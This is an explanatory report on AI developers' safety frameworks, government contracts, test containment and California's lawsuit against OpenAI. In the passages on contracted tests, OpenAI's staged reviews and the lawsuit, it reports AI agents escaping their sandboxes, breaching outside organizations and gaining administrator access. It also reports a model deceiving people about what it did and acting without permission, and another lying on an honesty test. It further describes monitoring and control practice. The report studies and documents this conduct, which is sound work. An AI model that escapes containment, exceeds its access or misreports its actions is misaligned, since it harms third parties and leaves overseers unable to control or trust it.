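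These clauses are also poorly suited to cases where the agency has done nothing wrong but Anthropic has found that the model itself is dangerous. A developer whose safety framework may require it to withdraw a model should therefore allow for that in its contracts. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer could check for such a clause when reviewing major contracts. The customer would then have to pay for a backup system for any work that can't stop.

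### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In 2026, the US Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) excluded Anthropic from its supply chain because of a disagreement over two forbidden uses. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history, most of which is undisputed.

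US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic couldn't technically enforce these limits or see how the department used its model, so it relied on the department to follow them.

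That autumn, the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, which left its negotiators little room to compromise.

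Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. The company also argued that a limit of "all lawful uses" would not be enough because AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It considered the two bans essential to its purpose. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

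The department mainly argued that the government, not a supplier, decides how the military uses its tools. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had other vendors who would never have a veto over it. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, also warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, argues that even if a supplier bears no ill will, commanders can't be certain that a system they rely on will be available when the supplier reserves control over some lawful uses.

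According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. The court described this as an offer to permit exceptions, but Michael described it as a demand for an approval role in military operations. The department's objection to the method was reasonable, since a commander in an emergency can't depend on a supplier answering the phone. The parties could have tried to agree on exceptions in advance, such as automatic defence against incoming missiles.

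On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the bans. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

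The formal designation followed on 3 March. It was based on two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts, and the courts reached opposite results.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk the law describes** | An "adversary" sabotages or subverts a national security system | Someone sabotages a system, maliciously adds unwanted functions, extracts data or "otherwise manipulate[s]" it |
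| **Court** | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court for the District of Columbia (D.C. Circuit) |
| **Does the law require bad intent?** | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| **Result** | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond first. She also found that Anthropic didn't meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk. The government had dropped its claim that the company could interfere with a model already in use, and the department tests each new model before approving it. She noted that Michael had emailed Anthropic the day after the designation saying they were "very close" to agreement. Her ruling allowed the department to choose another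 supplier but not to impose the wider penalties. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

The D.C. Circuit interpreted the law before it more broadly. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, whatever the motive. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, argues that the ruling exposes suppliers to punishment for ordinary contract terms. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

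The courts also weighed similar evidence differently. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. The court accepted the department's fear that a refusal during a real operation could cost lives. Judge Lin considered what appear to be the same two incidents. In her account, the refusals came from the ordinary commercial version of Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. She also found it undisputed that Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to the operation.

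At a hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the department could simply decline to buy Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). That would have met much of the department's concern about relying on the model. But the department also worried that contractors would use Claude in systems they built for it, and declining to buy directly from Anthropic would not have prevented that. A contract clause covering those systems might have prevented it without labelling the company a risk. The D.C. Circuit nevertheless accepted Hegseth's finding that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

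Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a developer can face exclusion over a restriction it stated openly before anyone signed a contract. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials asked the court to reconsider, partly because the ruling could deter developers from setting safeguards at all. Anthropic told the California court that it could lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if the government's measures were restored.

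On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warn that government contractors that rely on Anthropic's models face legal risk and possible disruption until Anthropic wins.

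Other parts of the government are still buying Claude. The General Services Administration, which arranges purchases for federal agencies, suspended Anthropic's models on one of its platforms in February but signed a new agreement with the company in October. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) describes a 40% discount for federal, state and local governments, and says about 500 government organizations in the United States use Claude.

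### OpenAI's agreement with the department

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. Most of what the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded about that agreement comes from a leaked memo by Amodei. In it, he called a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had allegedly agreed on "safety theater" and accused them of lying about the issues. Amodei was writing about a rival during his own dispute, and the court didn't have to decide whether he was right, so his memo is weak evidence of how OpenAI's contract treats surveillance or autonomous weapons.

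Hegseth's January order applied to every AI contract, so OpenAI presumably had to accept some form of "any lawful use" clause. Even if the contract allows every lawful use, a safety layer could still limit what the model does. Anthropic, by contrast, had two bans in its contract but no technical way to enforce them. A technical limit doesn't depend on the customer keeping its word, but it can block a legitimate request at a bad moment, which the department said it feared from Claude. Whether OpenAI's safeguards would block either of the disputed uses remains unconfirmed.

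### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Banks had a different objection to Anthropic's terms. They accepted the need to check for misuse but didn't want Anthropic's staff to read their data. Many regulated companies had used zero data retention, under which Anthropic analyses each prompt and answer and then discards them. Starting with its Fable 5 model, Anthropic ended this option for its most capable models and kept the data for 30 days. It argued that sophisticated misuse spreads across many tasks, sessions and accounts, so checking one conversation at a time would miss it.

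Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that this stopped some companies from using the models because they would have had to notify their customers, rewrite contracts and satisfy internal rules on storing sensitive material. Some companies also have rules on who may see privileged legal documents or information that could move markets.

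Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in September 2026, after consulting more than 100 customers. Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group whose members include large US banks, spent months working with the company on the requirements. They wanted to settle who would hold the data and the encryption keys, what automated review could access, and when a person could look at the data.

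Under the new arrangement, a bank can store its activity data in its own cloud account, with its own encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this activity for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for stolen login details. If the systems find something, they alert the bank. The bank's staff decide whether to investigate, and no Anthropic employee reviews the data.

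The table compares this with Anthropic's other arrangements, including Claude Gov, its version for national security agencies.

| Arrangement | Who keeps the activity data | What automated review can detect | Who can review an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Zero data retention** | Nobody at Anthropic, once it has analysed the data | Misuse visible in a single interaction | Nobody can return to the discarded data |
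| **30-day retention** | Anthropic | Patterns over up to 30 days | Anthropic's staff |
| **Enterprise Frontier Safeguards** | The customer, if it chooses this option | Patterns over a window of undisclosed length | The customer's staff |
| **Claude Gov** | The government or its contractors | A risk score for each prompt | Not Anthropic, which can't see the scores |

Suppose a thief steals a bank employee's login and uses Claude over ten nights to write malicious software, a few harmless-looking pieces at a time. Each request might pass the check under zero retention. The new safeguards could detect the unusual hours and the connection between the pieces, and the bank could cancel the login the next morning. Anthropic would have provided the detection without its staff reading the bank's files.

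The arrangement works best when the bank is the victim. If a senior employee is misusing Claude, or the bank has too few people to check its alerts, Anthropic may never learn of the problem. It then could not close the account under its Usage Policy, and might miss an incident it has a legal duty to report. Anthropic could reduce this risk without seeing the bank's data by requiring the bank to confirm within 24 hours that someone had reviewed each serious alert. The contract could also require the bank to tell Anthropic about confirmed attempts to build a weapon, with client names removed.

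Eligible customers get zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the new safeguards reach them. Anthropic had ended that option for these models because it made sophisticated misuse hard to detect, so it has temporarily accepted a weaker check on misuse to keep or win these customers. It planned to make the safeguards broadly available later in the autumn. Anthropic charges nothing for them, but customers that store their own data pay their cloud provider for the storage and must staff the alert queue themselves.

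### Who is responsible for a contracted test?

Developers also hire outside firms to test their models, and the contract has to assign responsibility for keeping a test contained. Setup mistakes led to the incident at Irregular, which was testing OpenAI's models, and to Anthropic's models breaching three organizations during tests.

A faulty setup explains how the models reached the internet, but responsibility also depends on who had agreed to build the barrier, who had agreed to check it, and whether the developer approved the settings. How OpenAI and Irregular had divided those jobs is unconfirmed.

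A testing firm that runs the computers should usually be responsible for the network settings, since it can change them. The developer should still check them before the test starts, because it knows more about what its model can do and might underestimate the danger if it relied on the firm's word. For example, the contract could require the firm to show that a harmless program inside the test can't reach an outside website, and require the developer to approve the result. Both should have the right to stop the test, and one named person should watch the outgoing traffic while it runs. If a model reaches a real company, the developer can't use the contract to pass its legal reporting duties to the firm.

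Confidentiality can make a fault in a test network more dangerous if the firm running it tests models for several developers. Suppose the firm discovers on Monday, while testing one developer's model, that the network is connected to the internet, and another developer's model is due to run on it on Tuesday. If the first developer's contract forbids the firm to reveal anything about its test, the firm may hesitate to explain why Tuesday's test has to wait. An exception in the contract could let the firm warn its other clients about the fault without naming the first developer or its model. The exception should also let the firm contact any company whose systems a model has entered, even before the lawyers agree on who was at fault.

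## Why do written commitments and actual practice drift apart?

The people preparing a model's release may not know about one of the company's promises, or the person responsible for keeping it may have moved to another job. The company may have built new systems that its policy doesn't describe. Managers may also decide that a rule is too burdensome and change it. Only this last cause requires a decision, so a company can drift from its policy for months before anyone notices.

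### Promises that don't reach the release process

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, claims that OpenAI broke SB 53 at least three times in 2026. The claim, reported on 14 September in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), concerns the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI released all three after publishing its Frontier Governance Framework (FGF) in May, but none of their system cards gave a risk tier for any of the FGF's four risk areas. The complaint centres on loss of control, because OpenAI assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, which has no such category.

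OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance with SB 53 and that it shares its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It also repeated that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, but didn't explain the missing tiers.

Whether OpenAI broke a promise depends on what OpenAI wrote in the FGF.

| Subject | Wording in the FGF | What it commits OpenAI to |
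|---|---|---|
| **Using tiers** | OpenAI estimates risks "where appropriate and practicable using risk tiers" | Tiers for some risks, with room to decide when they are practicable |
| **Assessing loss of control** | OpenAI currently estimates "the severity and probability of harm" from loss of control, cyberattacks and CBRN weapons | An estimate for all three |
| **Accepting the remaining risk** | "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" | An internal review, which OpenAI could carry out without publishing the tiers |
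| **Publishing the results** | "We also publish details of these assessments in system cards or in other reporting" | Some details when a model launches, but not necessarily a tier |

OpenAI promised to estimate the risk of losing control of a model and to publish details of the assessment at launch. It didn't promise to publish a tier for every area, and it has no tiers for manipulation.

The alignment section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a honeypot evaluation (a test that tempts a model to misbehave) and discusses models that reason about how they will be graded. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra is much less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful actions such as circumventing controls. These results help readers judge the risk of losing control, but a comparison with an older model doesn't establish how likely or severe the harm would be.

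The complaint's objection to the missing conclusion is therefore stronger than its objection to the missing labels, which is weak. SB 53 also requires a summary of the developer's catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. The Attorney General would have to decide whether the alignment results count as that summary for loss of control, or whether OpenAI published one elsewhere.

If the Midas Project is right, a likely explanation is that OpenAI added a legal framework in May but kept preparing system cards around the PF's categories. OpenAI could prevent this by adding the FGF's four areas to its system card template and not letting the release manager publish a card until each area has a written conclusion.

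The Midas Project's earlier complaint, from February 2026, concerned the meaning of a condition in the PF. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated High for cybersecurity. According to Nolan (2026), in the Fortune news report *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the PF requires special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The group argued that OpenAI had launched the model without these safeguards. The FGF did not exist yet, so the group treated the PF as the framework that SB 53 required OpenAI to follow.

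OpenAI replied that the safeguards apply only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Its tests and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), had found no such autonomy in the model. OpenAI acknowledged that the PF's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the model's system card. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

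The timing counts against OpenAI's reading, because the company published the clarification together with the model that needed it. The company's finding on autonomy is also uncertain. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. In the FGF, OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, but it did not do so for autonomy in February.

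The allegation is plausible but unproven. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by amending the Preparedness Framework before the launch and explaining the new condition.

A rule can also fail to apply because of how a company describes a release. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher gives the Midas Project's account of a February 2026 update to Google's Gemini 3 "Deep Think" mode. The update scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Google said the existing evaluations applied because the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro. It later added that it had run further evaluations confirming that the launch was safe.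 A week afterwards, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led the Midas Project to suspect that the updated mode had already been using the new model.

That suspicion is unconfirmed, but if a company's release process starts only when someone registers a new model name, a large upgrade under an old name could skip it. A change in performance should trigger the process instead.

A precise number doesn't prevent this kind of dispute either. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty. According to Gallagher, a week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on that test. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control may be greater for models that act on their own. xAI could have settled the question in advance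 by listing which models the limit covered.

### When the owner moves

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which measured catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes the report. The disagreement might partly be about what "disbanded" means, since a company can spread a team's members across other departments and continue the work there.

OpenAI has continued to rate models under its safety framework. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on 5 November the company gave a Critical rating to a model for finding security flaws. Someone must therefore still be assessing models, but the ratings don't establish who, or whether they have as much time and authority as the Preparedness team had.

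The FGF lists the "Head of Preparedness" among the officers who can propose changes to it. If OpenAI has abolished that post, it should correct the list and name a successor. Otherwise, an engineer who found an outdated test might send her proposal to a post that no longer exists.

Duties that nobody wrote down in full are the most likely to be lost in a reorganization. Suppose a specialist agrees in a meeting to retest a model's biological-weapons filters every three months, but the official record requires only "regular" tests. She then moves to a product team, and her successor runs the tests once a year. He hasn't broken the written rule, but her colleagues no longer have the quarterly tests they were relying on.

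A developer can reduce this risk by assigning duties to roles instead of people and requiring a signed handover. The specialist and her successor would review the open commitments together, including informal ones, and the head of safety would keep any duty that nobody accepted. The company should update the register on the day of the reorganization, because reminders sent to the old team may go unread.

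### When the document falls behind the systems

OpenAI does not appear to have published its rewritten Preparedness Framework by late November. Constantin had connected the rewrite to Astra approaching the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. When OpenAI confirmed Astra's rating on 1 September, it still linked to its page on version 2 of the framework.

OpenAI designed version 2 of its Preparedness Framework partly to keep up with faster releases. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. OpenAI therefore added automated tests that it could run frequently.

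Under version 2, OpenAI requires safeguards "irrespective of deployment plans" once a model reaches Critical. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test in July, seven weeks before the company designated its first Critical model, so this requirement did not yet formally apply. The FGF didn't clearly cover the test either, because its risk assessments cover deployed models and only some internal uses.

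By November, OpenAI's practice had gone beyond its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI now requires a model to pass a safety review before employees can use it for ordinary work and another before public release, whether or not the model reaches a capability threshold such as High.

The protections also change from stage to stage. OpenAI relies most on containment and monitoring during research, when it knows least about how a model will behave. It restricts what each model can do on its computer, isolates its work in a virtual machine and cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI then has its strongest models try to break out. As a model gets wider access, OpenAI relies more on evidence that the model behaves as intended and on the controls built into its products.

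A safety case combines this evidence with the claim it supports and the assumptions behind it. If OpenAI wanted to give employees a new coding agent, for example, the claim might be that the agent couldn't copy files to an outside server without someone noticing. The evidence might include failed attempts to break out and a test in which monitors caught 98 of 100 suspicious actions. One assumption might be that the model writes down its reasoning, which the monitors read. If a later version stopped writing down its reasoning, the reviewers would know to reopen the case.

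A safety case can identify dangers that a capability threshold misses. In September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and sometimes went ahead without asking permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Neither fault required the model to be more capable. Thezvi doubts that OpenAI's plan for safety cases would be enough, but considers it far better than current practice if the company carries it out fully.

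OpenAI's staged reviews make its practice stricter than its formal policy, which is safer than the reverse. But a new manager could relax the reviews without amending the Preparedness Framework, because version 2 doesn't include them. OpenAI could prevent this by adding the reviews to the next version, with a rule for who may waive one.

### When a company loosens a rule on purpose

Anthropic and OpenAI have both changed their frameworks to account for competitors with weaker safeguards. Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, while version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework kept its requirements but added a way to relax them.

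One reason for Anthropic's change was competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Gallagher. Another reason, according to Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original RSP, was that the pledge created "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude from tests that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because a different conclusion would have required a costly slowdown. He doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under that pressure.

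The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is some evidence that Karnofsky's worry also applies at another company, OpenAI. A High rating could have triggered extra safeguards, and OpenAI interpreted its rule in a way that made them unnecessary. That interpretation may have been correct, but OpenAI had the incentive Karnofsky describes.

A developer could also relieve that pressure while keeping the pledge, by having outsiders, who would lose less from a delay, decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. This would make the tests more credible, but it wouldn't answer Kaplan's objection, because the company would still have to slow down while its competitors continued.

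The Midas Project sees Anthropic's change as proof that companies abandon voluntary promises when keeping them becomes expensive. Gallagher quotes a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient. She also argues that the Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF), Anthropic's legal document, is much thinner than the RSP and attaches no binding safeguards to its risk tiers. Anthropic says it keeps the two documents separate so that it can use the RSP to express its own view of best practice.

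OpenAI's clause on competitors' releases is narrower. According to The Decoder, it applies only if overall risk doesn't increase. The reasoning is that strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm if criminals can already get dangerous help from a competitor's model.

This reasoning works better for some dangers than for others. If a competitor's model already gives anyone instructions for a particular cyberattack, blocking the same instructions may achieve little. But a competitor's carelessness doesn't make it safer for OpenAI to run a model that might escape its controls, because two badly contained models are more dangerous than one. The condition that overall risk must not increase should therefore rule out most uses of the clause for loss-of-control risks.

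The clause could still let standards fall in steps. Suppose one developer releases a model with weak safeguards, a second lowers its safeguards to slightly above that level, and the first cites the second's decision when it next relaxes its rules. Each company might find that its change added little risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to stay more protective than the competitor. This slows the decline but doesn't set a minimum level of protection.

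### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company's testing did not match what it had told the public. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the case as the first by a state over the cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. Its cover cites the Unfair Competition Law (Business and Professions Code, beginning at section 17200), which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also cites section 3494 of the Civil Code, which concerns public nuisances, those that affect a whole community or a considerable number of people. The cover doesn't cite SB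 53, and whether the state relies on it elsewhere in the case is unconfirmed.

The state makes these main allegations:

- OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards while training and experimenting with its models, and tested them in an environment with exploitable flaws.
- It assured the public that it ran these tests under strict control and constant oversight, but failed to follow its own internal policies.
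- In the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources.
- Its experimental agents also broke into its own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems.
- It obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

OpenAI also told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are self-reported cases, not confirmed cyberattacks. Some may not have harmed anyone outside OpenAI.

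OpenAI says the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri points to the company's detailed published reports, stronger safeguards and new system for disclosing misaligned behaviour. He also says the company has engaged constructively with the Attorney General and will continue to do so, which conflicts with the allegation of obstruction.

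Four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies that month, making similar claims under the same law, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). But OpenAI could still have handled the problem badly even if all developers share it. To defend itself against the claim about misleading statements, OpenAI would need to show that its descriptions of its testing were accurate when it made them.

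California is asking for court orders requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged violations and test its models safely. It also wants OpenAI to return money or property gained through unfair competition, give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay penalties of up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both named defendants, the penalties would total at most $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. A court might count violations differently, but the orders and the loss of profits would probably matter more than the penalties. No court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

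The lawsuit could change how developers think about voluntary promises. A company can leave a promise out of its SB 53 framework to avoid penalties for breaking it. But if it advertises the promise and then breaks it, the state may argue that the advertising was misleading. *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* describes the Unfair Competition Law as deliberately broad enough to cover new kinds of deception.

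OpenAI also made a relevant promise in its legal framework, the FGF, which describes model execution as "sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models run in isolation with limited outgoing connections. If the state proved that the July tests didn't match this description, it might have grounds for a claim under SB 53 as well. OpenAI could reply that it had isolated the models and they found a way around the restrictions, or that the FGF didn't cover that research.

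### How a framework may change

A developer may need to weaken a commitment, for instance because a test no longer measures anything useful. SB 53 lets a large developer do this if it publishes and justifies any material change within 30 days, and company procedures add further steps.

| Document | Who controls a change | What the company has to publish |
|---|---|---|
| **FGF (OpenAI, legal)** | OpenAI's lawyers run the process; a board committee and the Irish directors oversee material updates | A changelog with the changes and justifications, within 30 days of a material update |
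| **PF (OpenAI, voluntary)** | The SAG reviews the change; the chief executive or a designee decides | No deadline under SB 53 while the FGF is the legal framework |
| **FCF (Anthropic, legal)** | Internal approval process unconfirmed | The new version and a justification, within 30 days of a material change |
| **RSP (Anthropic, voluntary)** | The board approves changes, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust | No deadline under SB 53 while the FCF is the legal framework |

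SB 53 requires a review at least once a year. OpenAI's FGF lists other reasons to consider a revision, including new model capabilities, changes in the law and incidents elsewhere in the industry. A company that waited for its next yearly review after a serious incident could spend months following rules it already knew were inadequate.

Even a small edit can be material. If a developer replaces "we will test every model" with "we will test every significantly new model", the two added words could exempt a powerful upgrade like the one in the dispute over Deep Think. To check, the developer could apply both wordings to its last ten releases. The change is material if any release would have needed a test under the old wording but not under the new one.

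A careful procedure would continue in this order:

1. The person proposing the change writes down the old rule, the new rule and the reason.
2. The owner of the affected risk explains which protections would become weaker.
3. Someone who isn't responsible for the next release checks whether the change would make that release easier.
4. The company's decision-maker approves or rejects the change, and the lawyers decide whether it is material.
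5. Staff update the crosswalk, the commitments register and the release templates before the new rule takes effect.
6. The company publishes both versions and its reasons.

The third step matters because a change can be sensible in general and still be convenient for the company when it is made. If the new rule would help a release already in progress, the company could apply the old rule to that release and the new one to later models. It could make an exception for corrections that make the rule stricter.

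Anthropic has claimed that the law prevents developers from quietly abandoning their commitments. This is largely true of the text of a legal framework. If Anthropic removed an important safeguard from the FCF, it would have to publish and defend the change. It could still abandon the safeguard, but researchers and customers would soon know.

The law doesn't fully prevent a developer from acting on a change to its framework before publishing it. A company might loosen its framework on 1 June, release a model under the new version on 10 June and publish that version on 1 July. The Attorney General could argue that the company had to follow the old version until it published the new one, but no court appears to have decided the question. A developer could avoid the problem by publishing each change before relying on it.

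The claim is weaker for voluntary policies. Anthropic explained why it dropped the pledge to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, but SB 53 didn't require it to. Another company could rewrite a voluntary policy without announcing the change, although it would risk a claim that it had misled the public if it kept advertising the old promise.

A commitment can also weaken while its wording stays the same. If the Midas Project is right about GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI narrowed a rule by explaining it differently in a system card. A company can also stop running a test. Neither requires an edit to the framework, so the 30-day rule may never apply. Someone has to compare the company's releases with its promises to discover such a lapse, and usually needs access to its internal records.
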